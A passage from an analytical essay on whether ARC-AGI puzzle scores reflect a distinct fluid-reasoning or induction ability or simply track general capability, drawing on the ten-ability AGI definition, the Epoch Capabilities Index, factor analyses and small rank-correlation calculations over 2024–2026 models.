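| Induction | 4% | 2% | Raven's matrices |
| Theory of mind | 2% | 2% | Questions about what people know or believe |
| Planning | 1% | 1% | Travel plans and block-stacking problems |
| Adaptation | 1% | 0% | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test |

The ARC grid puzzles fall under induction, which means discovering the rules behind something. Raven's matrices are a standard intelligence test in which people work out the pattern in a set of figures and pick the missing one. The researchers test models on private sets of these matrices, once in words and once in pictures, with each version worth up to two points. A model earns both points if it does as well as the top 10% of people, one if it is above average but below the top 10%, and none if it is below average.

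They connect ARC-AGI-3 with adaptation. In the card-sorting test, the player sorts cards by a hidden rule and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning, and the player has to notice the change and find the new rule. A player who makes fewer than 15 errors earns the point.

A perfect ARC score would therefore add at most 4 points out of 100 for the grid puzzles and 1 for the games. ARC scores themselves don't count, so a model would earn these points only if its ability carried over to Raven's matrices and card sorting. GPT-5 scored 57% in total and already had half the points for induction. Perfect induction would have raised its total to 59%, and also passing the card-sorting test would have raised it to 60%. A model with every ability except these two would score 95%, though Chollet would say it lacked what makes a mind intelligent.

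The 4% comes from Hendrycks and colleagues' choice to weight the ten abilities equally, not from evidence about how much induction matters. They chose equal weights because they don't know which abilities matter most in AI systems, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They note that fluid reasoning tests strongly predict people's performance on other cognitive tests, but that this may not hold for AI. So they treat these tests as a measure of abstract reasoning and adaptability, "not as a strong proxy for the AI's overall intelligence", which is close to a pure version of the separate-ability view.

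*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the points, because a plain average can give a high total to a system that almost completely lacks something essential. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which is hard to reconcile with a simple sum.

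One alternative is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its total would be zero however good it was at ARC. But a system with full marks on everything except induction would score 6 out of 10 on reasoning, which gives an ordinary average of 96% and a geometric mean of about 95%. Induction counts for little in both cases because it is one part of one of the ten abilities. To give it more weight, you would have to argue, as Chollet does, that the other abilities depend on it.

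Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares Chollet's definition of intelligence, the ten-ability definition and Google DeepMind's, which grades performance and breadth. He concludes that they are "three quantities", not three estimates of the same one. Chollet's definition is about how efficiently a system learns, while the ten-ability test mostly measures what it can do. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, sides with Chollet, arguing that a large set of inefficiently learned skills isn't general intelligence.

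That criticism is only partly fair to the ten-ability test, which does give points for learning. Memory storage, worth 10%, measures continual learning of new information, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. The card-sorting test counts the mistakes made before finding the rule, which is close to what Chollet means by efficiency, but it is worth only one point.

### Fluid reasoning, induction or coloured grids

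If ARC measures a separate ability, it could be any of three things. The broadest is fluid reasoning, which many reasoning tests also measure. A narrower one is induction, which means finding a rule from examples. The narrowest is skill with coloured grids, which might include reading rows of digits as pictures, copying a large grid without mistakes, and knowing what kind of rule ARC's designers tend to use. This skill would be too specific to appear in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

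More grid puzzles can't tell these apart, but reasoning tests without grids can.

Letter-string analogies are one such test. For example, if abc becomes abd, what should ijk become? The solver has to infer a rule from an example, as in ARC, but there is no picture. The creativity benchmark *AGC-Bench* (2026) uses such analogies to measure fluid reasoning.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's ProofGrid benchmark is less similar to ARC. Models write, check and repair proofs in a logical notation whose symbols have no real-world meaning. The researchers say this requires fluid intelligence because subject knowledge doesn't help. But the tasks mostly require deduction, since the model is given the rules and has to work out what follows from them. Deduction and induction are different narrow abilities within fluid reasoning.

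Better models tend to do better at everything, so the thing to look for is whether models that are strong at ARC *for their general capability* are also strong at these other tests for their general capability. The candidates predict different answers:

| What ARC measures beyond general capability | New ARC-style grids | Letter-string analogies | Logical proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
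| Induction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skill with coloured grids | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing | No | No | No |

ProofGrid gives some reason to think that a model can do well on exams and still be weak at abstract reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, slightly beating o3. On ProofGrid it was consistently in the bottom half of the 24 models tested, and in one proof-writing task it scored 6% to o3's 22%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think that many benchmarks let models rely on memorised knowledge and shortcuts, and that ProofGrid prevents this.

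A result like o4-mini's could also arise if one of the tests is too easy, because a test can't show which of two models is better when both score close to 100%. On MATH 500, another mathematics test, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within four points of one another, while on one ProofGrid task they ranged from 35% to 94%. A harder test of the same general capability would also spread them out. A result like o4-mini's would be better evidence of a separate ability if the models scored well below 100% on both tests.

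*AGC-Bench* shows one way to test statistically for a separate ability. It tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. To check whether this factor was just fluid reasoning, it predicted each model's creativity scores from the model's letter-string accuracy, subtracted the predictions and analysed what was left. A common factor remained, so the paper concluded that creativity isn't just fluid reasoning.

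Researchers could do the same with ARC, but subtracting a single test isn't enough. If letter-string accuracy has a loading of 0.8 on general capability, it captures 64% of the variation in general capability. The remaining 36% still affects every creative domain, so the leftover factor could partly be general capability. For ARC, it would be better to estimate a general score from many benchmarks, subtract it from both the ARC and letter-string scores, and test whether the remainders are correlated.

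### Does a theory of people apply to machines?

Psychologists derived the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from people's test scores, and a language model doesn't have to be organised like a person. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. A person is unlikely to have that profile, because someone who couldn't store new memories could never have learned the mathematics. GPT-5 learned it during training, which ends before anyone uses the model. If a model can have one of these abilities without the other, the theory's other groupings may not hold for machines either, including the one that puts induction and deduction together.

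Hendrycks and colleagues answer that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural checklist. They don't assume that the abilities are related in AI systems as they are in people. This is a good defence of their definition of AGI, but it gives less support to the claim that induction is a distinct ability in machines, because a list of abilities to test doesn't show which results will correlate.

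An AI system can also use one strength to make up for another weakness, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion." For example, a system that can't store documents for later might hold them all in its working memory. Something similar could affect ARC scores. When Patel's friends had Claude write programs to solve the puzzles, its score depended partly on how well it could code. An ARC score that measures induction in people might therefore measure a mixture of induction and programming in a model.

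The other main objection is that scores on tests with different content can still be correlated, as Spearman found with people. The same seems to be true of AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a similar 79.4% in its own analysis. The ten-ability test also provides weak evidence of this, since seven of the ten scores rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and none fell.

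*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* argues that many benchmarks measure the same thing, so researchers need tests of more distinct and basic abilities. That may be right, but we can call a new test distinct only if its scores diverge from those on other tests. Some pairs of existing tests may already diverge. Krakauer reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. However, he counts correlations from as few as five models as robust, so a single pair like this is weak evidence.

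A separate ability can matter even if scores on it closely follow scores on other abilities. Newer cars tend to have both better engines and better brakes, so the two are correlated, yet an inspector still checks the brakes because a good engine won't stop the car. Hendrycks and colleagues can likewise reasonably insist on testing induction before anyone calls a system AGI. But if ARC scores can be predicted from other benchmarks, a model's ARC score adds little to what we could already have guessed about it.

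## The case that ARC is one more reading of a single general capability

Anyone who knows how a model did on a few hard tests can usually guess how it will do on another, even one on a different subject. People who hold the single-capability view therefore expect ARC to follow the same pattern until somebody shows that it doesn't.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI checked how far pairs of benchmarks agree about which models are better. It used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on each test and ignore the size of the gaps between them. That suits benchmarks, because a gain of ten points can be easy in the middle of the scale and very hard near the top. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The write-up counts 17 benchmarks in one place and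 15 in another. It also swaps the two category figures once, but it describes agreement as "nearly as high" across categories as within them, which only fits this way round.)

The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is small. If maths and coding were mostly separate abilities, a maths test should correlate much more strongly with another maths test than with a coding test.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from AI improving over time, since a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on nearly any test. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many years of models therefore tend to correlate more, and that some of the benchmark pairs it compared have as few as five models in common.

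Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, maths and code. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After he subtracted that trend, all ten correlations between the benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71. So a model that scored above the trend for its release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

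In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for a dimension shared across benchmarks. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, and here it captured about half. The benchmarks that counted most towards it included science questions, coding, maths and games, yet their weights were all positive and similar in size.

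To see which components were real, Burnham compared them with components from random data of the same shape, a check called parallel analysis. Apart from the first, only one was even borderline. It gave positive weight to tests of doing work on a computer and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and very hard maths. Burnham named it "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

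That leaves nearly half the variance looking like noise, but some of it may reflect real differences in ability. Component analysis finds a dimension only if several benchmarks share it, so an ability tested by just one benchmark looks like noise. Burnham also had to fill in missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably made the main pattern look stronger than it was.

### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

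The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, turns the idea of a shared dimension into a single score for each AI model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they adapted from item response theory. Exam boards use that theory to compare students who took different papers. The core of it is one equation:

```
expected score = σ( α × (C − D) )        where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
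```

- C is the AI model's capability. Each model has one C for all benchmarks, and this number is the ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals D should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or how fast scores rise as capability passes D.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. It flattens at both ends, because a weak model can improve a lot and still fail everything, and a strong one has little left to gain.

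Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with a capability of 150, the equation gives

ARC-AGI: σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97) = 72%

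WeirdML: σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37) = 59%

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. Ho and colleagues interpret how steeply scores rise with ECI as a sign of how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a small gain in ECI takes a model from solving almost none to solving almost all. The steeper rise on ARC-AGI therefore doesn't make it a purer measure of general capability.

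A computer fits the values of C, D and α by searching for the set that best reproduces all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

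Giving each model a single C assumes that one number can describe what it can do. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true and that they chose it for simplicity, but the equation still predicts scores well. It accounts for 71% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Epoch also reports a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI, though this is high partly because each benchmark helps determine the index. The correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96, so the index describes some benchmarks much less well than others.

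### What a separate ability would leave behind

A model's residual is its actual score minus the score the equation predicts. If the equation predicts 60% on ARC and the model gets 75%, its residual is +15 points. Large residuals could be noise, but if ARC measured a separate ability, the same models would keep scoring higher than predicted, both on new ARC puzzles and on other tests that need that ability.

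Ho and colleagues found such patterns on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code and Google more for images.

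Epoch now measures such strengths by calculating a separate ECI for some subjects. The method, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps every benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates the model's capability from one subject's tests, for example maths. A model with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Researchers could look for a separate rule-finding ability in the same way, using ARC and some induction tests that don't involve grids.

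ARC's residuals are easy to misread, though, because its curve is so steep. Near the middle of the curve, one ECI point corresponds to about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 2 on WeirdML. If Epoch had underestimated a model's capability by three ECI points, the model would score about 16 percentage points above its ARC prediction without any special ability at puzzles. A fair comparison therefore has to allow for the uncertainty in each model's ECI.

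The current version of the ECI also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. *a benchmark is a sensor* describes a benchmark as an instrument, where the scatter of scores around its curve shows how precisely it measures capability. This is sensible for estimating general capability. But the equation includes only one capability, so any effect of a second one would end up in the noise. If ARC did measure a separate ability, the ECI would record it as a noisy benchmark. The ECI's success shows that one dimension explains much of the variation in scores, but it can't show that a particular benchmark measures nothing else.

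### One factor or three

Researchers have found different numbers of factors in benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance, more than is typical in studies of people. Krakauer gives their sample as 591 models and 12 benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac also found a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They warn that the general factor may be inflated because their benchmarks were rather alike.

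They also doubt that the factor is intelligence. Krakauer reports that they prefer to call it achievement, because it resembles crystallised intelligence and they saw little sign of the fluid kind. *Defining Intelligence* comes to a similar conclusion about AI in general. If the factor is achievement, Chollet could accept every correlation in this section. Benchmark scores would correlate because the tests all reward learned skill, and ARC would be the exception because it doesn't.

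If he is right that the shared dimension is achievement and ARC measures something else, ARC scores should correlate less strongly with the other benchmarks than those benchmarks do with one another. Some correlation would still fit his view, since fluid and crystallised intelligence are correlated in people too.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Scores on the tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so a general factor could still sit above these three, as it does in Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities. The language-modelling factor came from tasks such as predicting how a text continues. Few newer benchmarks test that directly, so a study of them would be unlikely to find this factor.

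*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) settles on a model with one factor, plus a few correlations between benchmarks that the factor doesn't explain. MMLU and GSM8K scores, for example, correlate more strongly than the factor predicts, perhaps because MMLU includes science and maths questions. The paper argues that adding factors would be futile, since they would correlate so highly that they could hardly be told apart.

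Krakauer thinks that the general factor has weakened. He divided models by release date and analysed four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) within each period:

| Period | Models | Variance in first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In the last period, a second component accounted for nearly all the remaining variance, and Krakauer links it to the arrival of reasoning models. But the 64% comes from only four models, which he acknowledges is too few for any statistical test. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

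He has slightly better evidence for an earlier fall, from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, but each figure comes from only seven models. Saturation could also explain part of the fall, since by 2024 the best models were close to full marks on some of these tests. In all seven samples large enough to test, parallel analysis supported only one factor. The general factor also doesn't seem to have kept shrinking. *One Capability or Many?*, which uses frontier models from August 2026, finds a first component more than five times as large as random data would produce.

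Krakauer also argues that, after accounting for the general factor, models trade one skill for another. When he subtracted the first component from his five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. His first component is close to an average of the five scores, and a model's deviations from its own average must sum to zero. With five equally weighted tests and similar leftover variance in each, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, so he would have found a value close to −0.24 even without trade-offs.

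Some pairs of benchmarks still correlated after the subtraction. The correlation was +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and +0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. This could mean that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills, though results from 19 models are only weak evidence.

The ADeLe Team, who propose a rival way of evaluating AI, doubt that counting factors can work at all on AI models. They argue that the method needs a stable population and a wide range of tests, and that AI research has neither. Factor analysis detects only abilities that vary between the systems in the sample, so an ability that every model has, or that none has, never appears as a factor.

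This objection matters for ARC because nearly all language models did badly on the puzzles until 2024. If they all lacked fluid intelligence, no analysis of their scores could have revealed it as a factor. So Chollet could have been right about what those models were missing, even though a single dimension described their scores very well.

The ADeLe Team's own solution is to define 18 abilities in advance, rate how much of each a question demands, and use the ratings to predict which questions a model will get right. They report that this works well on unfamiliar tasks and argue that a single dimension like the ECI can't predict as well. That may be true for individual questions, but it doesn't show that the 18 abilities vary independently. A model strong on most of them would still look generally capable.

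### Which of these analyses include ARC

Few of these results come from data with Chollet's puzzles in it:

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Dimensions | Includes Chollet's ARC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general, one smaller | Almost certainly not |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three | No |
| Krakauer, main analysis | 19 | 5 | One | No |
| Burnham | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 or later | One, plus a weak second | Almost certainly not |
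| Ho and colleagues | 179 | 38 | Assumes one | Yes |
| ECI, current version | 264 | 59 | Assumes one | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 |

Burnham started from essentially the same data as Ho and colleagues but kept only benchmarks created since 2023. This should have removed ARC, because the data contained the 2019 version. ARC is also absent from his lists of the most heavily weighted benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues took their tasks from HELM, a suite of language tests without grid puzzles. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models, and it is very unlikely that anyone had run ARC on all of them by 2023.

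The current ECI includes the ARC grid puzzles. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists them separately from the AI2 science test and doesn't list the ARC-AGI-3 games. How well ARC fits a single general capability depends on its own scores, and its inclusion in the ECI doesn't show that it fits. Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 doesn't show this either, because it summarises many pairs of benchmarks and ARC could be an exception.

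The factor studies therefore give only indirect evidence about ARC. Most benchmarks share a common factor, so ARC probably shares it too. That would be a good guess about a typical new test, but it is weaker for ARC because Chollet designed it to be different from other benchmarks.

The samples also leave out the systems most likely to break the pattern. Ho and colleagues deliberately avoided models that developers had tuned heavily for one benchmark, and the ECI requires scores on at least four benchmarks, so a program built only to solve ARC never enters the data. The correlations therefore describe models meant to be good at many things.

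### A deep ability or a contingent one

Burnham offers two explanations for the shared dimension that ARC may follow. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves their models at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes unrelated work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all these abilities at once.

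This resembles the old dispute between Spearman and Thomson about the general factor in human intelligence. The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but was useless for anything else. Early large language models, which learned to predict ordinary text, beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Correlations between test scores can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same scores. A company with a large budget will do well on every test, whether its money improves one general ability (the deep explanation) or many separate ones (the contingent explanation). The two explanations would predict different scores only if a company neglected something, and the big companies mostly work on the same things. Krakauer adds that they train on overlapping text from the internet and improve their models with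 known benchmarks in mind, both of which could produce correlations without any common ability.

Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. He notes that Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and that focus didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which they might not need if one ability governed everything. He admits that neither point is strong. What a model learns from specialised material might still carry over to other tasks.

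Ho and colleagues ran a test that could have strengthened the contingent explanation. They compared benchmarks whose scores AI companies had published with benchmarks that no company had mentioned. If companies were improving only the scores they advertise, their models should look more capable on the first group. The difference was 0.12 units on the paper's scale, equal to two or three months of progress, and wasn't statistically significant. This is evidence against simple gaming of benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out the contingent explanation, because companies working separately on every useful skill would raise scores on both groups.

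Burnham suggests a more direct test, which is to find an unusual benchmark that models can't have trained on and see whether it correlates with general capability. It should in a deep world, but not in a contingent one, where nobody would have done the work to improve models' scores on it. One difficulty he sees is that outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model. Another is that benchmarks top models do badly on attract attention, so the unusual tests people hear about are not a fair sample.

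ARC turns out to be a poor candidate. While it was still unfamiliar to AI companies, language models scored too low on it for correlations to mean much. By the time models scored well, companies knew about ARC, and OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public training set. Ho and colleagues therefore count ARC among the benchmarks that companies advertise.

New tests may face the same problem. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game to see whether models learn from experience, and reported that they struggle. Low scores across all models wouldn't settle the question. But if some models score higher before companies start training for the game, and those models are also the generally capable ones, that would favour the deep explanation.

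An experiment would be better evidence than any correlation. A developer could train one copy of a model only on maths and code and another only on rule-finding puzzles, then give both copies ARC and a range of other tests. If a deep ability exists and the training improves it, each copy should also get better at tasks it wasn't trained on. If the correlation instead depends on how developers happen to train their models, each copy should improve mainly at the tasks it was trained on.

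Whether ARC correlates with other benchmarks because they all measure a single general capability matters a great deal once a company decides to work on ARC in particular. If so, the company could raise its ARC score substantially only by making its model better at most other things. If the correlation is contingent, the company could raise its ARC score alone, and ARC would stop tracking the other benchmarks. The distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether today's ARC scores contain new information, since a score that can be predicted from other benchmarks is redundant either way.

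## Do ARC scores rise and fall with other benchmark scores?

If ARC measures general capability, a model's ECI should predict its ARC score about as well as it predicts other benchmark scores. If ARC measures something separate, some models should consistently score above or below that prediction. Both patterns are hard to detect because, for much of ARC's history, either nearly all models failed it or models scored close to full marks.

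### Three climbs from near zero

ARC-AGI-1 scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's announcement of o3's result. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's spending limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

ARC-AGI-2 came out three months later, and o3 scored 3% on it. In December 2025, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize (2025) was Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 69.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1%, according to AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores. The site also lists a verified score of 85%.

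ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, followed in March 2026, when the best score was 0.5%. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%, as ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the harness that treats all companies' models alike.

The table includes the models that set or nearly set these records and leaves out systems built specifically for ARC. A dash means no score is listed.

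| Model | Date | ECI | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | – | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 5% | – | – |
| o3 (preview) | December 2024 | – | 75.7–87.5% | – | – |
| o3 (released version) | April 2025 | 147.1 | – | 3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | – | 37.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | – | 69.2% | 0.5% |
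| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | 98% | 77.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 92.5% | 72.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | – | – | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 97.5% | – | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 98.5% | – | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | – | – | – | 100% |

All but one of the ECI values come from a single edition of the index, which Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, so its value of 167 comes from a later edition. Epoch AI warns that values can shift slightly whenever it adds new data. OpenAI itself reported Astra's score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

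The last row comes from TecStudio, a Brazilian technology site. Its article *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed the score, but doesn't name the harness. GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% with the harness that uses OpenAI's memory features, so the 100% may be a gain of 37 points over the older model or almost no gain, depending on the harness.

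On all three versions, the big gains came while the ECI was also rising fast. The ECI rose by 18 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and the released version of o3. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Knoop had taken ARC's long plateau as a sign that it was different from every other test, but the way the plateau ended looks much less unusual, because the models that ended it were also improving faster than usual on other benchmarks.

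Chollet could accept all of this. If reasoning models were the first to have some fluid intelligence, that could have raised their scores on other hard tests too. Scores rising in the same year are also weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same ability, because this would happen with almost any two benchmarks. A better test is whether the models that beat their contemporaries on ARC also beat them on other benchmarks.

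### A rank correlation from nine models

Nine general-purpose models have both an ARC-AGI-2 score and an ECI from the September edition. Rank 1 is the highest. The DeepSeek score comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, and the scores for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 come from AI Stats.

| Model | ECI | ECI rank | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 1 | 72.1% | 4 |
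| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 2 | 73.3% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 3 | 75.8% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 4 | 69.2% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 5 | 77.1% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 6 | 61.4% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.2 | 7 | 60.4% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 8 | 37.6% | 8 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 9 | 3% | 9 |

The correlations below are original arithmetic on this small sample, not published results. The rank correlation depends on the difference d between each model's two ranks:

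```
rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [ n × (n² − 1) ]
```

The squared differences add up to 28, so for all nine models

1 − 6 × 28 ÷ (9 × 80) = 0.77

Only o3 and Opus 4.5 are from 2025. Without them, the seven models of 2026 give

1 − 6 × 28 ÷ (7 × 48) = 0.50

Across both years, ARC-AGI-2 scores follow the ECI fairly closely. Their correlation of 0.77 is below the 0.90 that Epoch AI found for the typical benchmark, but nine models are too few to show that ARC is unusual. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 is also slightly too high, because ARC-AGI-2 is one of the benchmarks Epoch uses to calculate the ECI.

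The sample has other weaknesses. Some rows in AI Stats are plainly wrong. One gives GPT-4.5 a score of 80%, although Opus 4.5, released nine months later, scored 37.6%. Five of the nine models are from Anthropic, so the ranking partly compares successive versions of one product.

DeepSeek V4 Flash helps to rule out the possibility that ARC and ECI scores agree only because newer models do better on everything. It is the most recent of the nine models in the sample, but it ranks sixth on both lists. It is a small, cheap model, and its ARC score is about what we would expect from its general capability, not from its release date.

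### Range restriction, floors and ceilings

Dropping the two oldest models, o3 and Opus 4.5, cut the rank correlation from 0.77 to 0.50. On both tests, o3 came last and Opus 4.5 second-last, so including them had raised the correlation. The squared rank differences added up to 28 with or without them.

Statisticians call this range restriction. When everyone in a sample has similar ability, small quirks and errors decide their order, and a correlation that is strong in the wider population looks weak. For example, height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, but it would be a very good guide among players picked at random from the population.

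There is a standard formula for how much a correlation should shrink:

```
restricted r = r × k / √( 1 − r² + r² × k² )
```

Here k is the standard deviation in the narrow sample divided by the standard deviation in the wide one. For the ECI, the standard deviation is 3.4 points among all nine models and 1.8 among the seven from 2026, so k is about 0.52. With r = 0.77, the formula gives 0.53, close to the actual 0.50, although the formula was made for ordinary correlations and is only approximate for ranks. The narrower spread of ECI scores can therefore explain the weaker agreement within 2026, without assuming that ARC measures a separate ability.

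Correlations in a narrow sample can be misleading. The top five models are within 3.2 ECI points of one another, and the rank correlation between their ECI and ARC scores is −0.40. The formula predicts about +0.40, but with five models chance could easily produce either figure, so the negative correlation is weak evidence that more capable models are worse at ARC.

Uncertainty in the ECI also limits the correlation. Epoch's 90% intervals for the seven 2026 models average about four points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.2 points. The models' ECIs have a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, so up to 45% of the variance among them could be error. In that case, even a perfect test of general capability would correlate with their ECIs at only about 0.74. The true limit is probably higher, because some of the error shifts all the models' scores up or down together and doesn't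 affect their order.

The range of scores also narrows when a test is too hard or too easy for the models. In the spring of 2026, every model tested on ARC-AGI-3 scored 1.5% or less, and a difference between 0.4% and 0.5% is almost no evidence of which model is better. On ARC-AGI-1, scores are now close to the maximum. Opus 4.8 beats DeepSeek V4 Flash by 3.5 points on that test, at 92.5% to 89%, but by nearly 11 points on ARC-AGI-2. The difference in ability between the two models is the same on both tests, but their ARC-AGI-1 scores have less room to differ because they are close to 100%.

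ARC scores also depend on a model's reasoning effort setting, which controls how long it reasons before it answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 46% on ARC-AGI-2 at its lowest effort and 61.4% at its highest. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, ARC Prize measured 38.6% for GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum, both with the standard harness. These differences are larger than most of those between the seven 2026 models. We shouldn't expect an ECI that mixes results from several effort settings to predict very precisely an ARC score measured at one setting.

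### Predicting ARC-AGI-1 from the ECI

Residuals are a better test than ranks, because they show which models break the pattern and by how much. Epoch's published curve for ARC-AGI, with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, makes it possible to calculate some. Putting each model's ECI into the equation gives these predictions:

| Model | Predicted ARC-AGI-1 | Actual | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
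| GPT-4o | 3% | 5% | +2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 87% | 89% | +2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 98% | +11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 92.5% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 97.5% | +1 |

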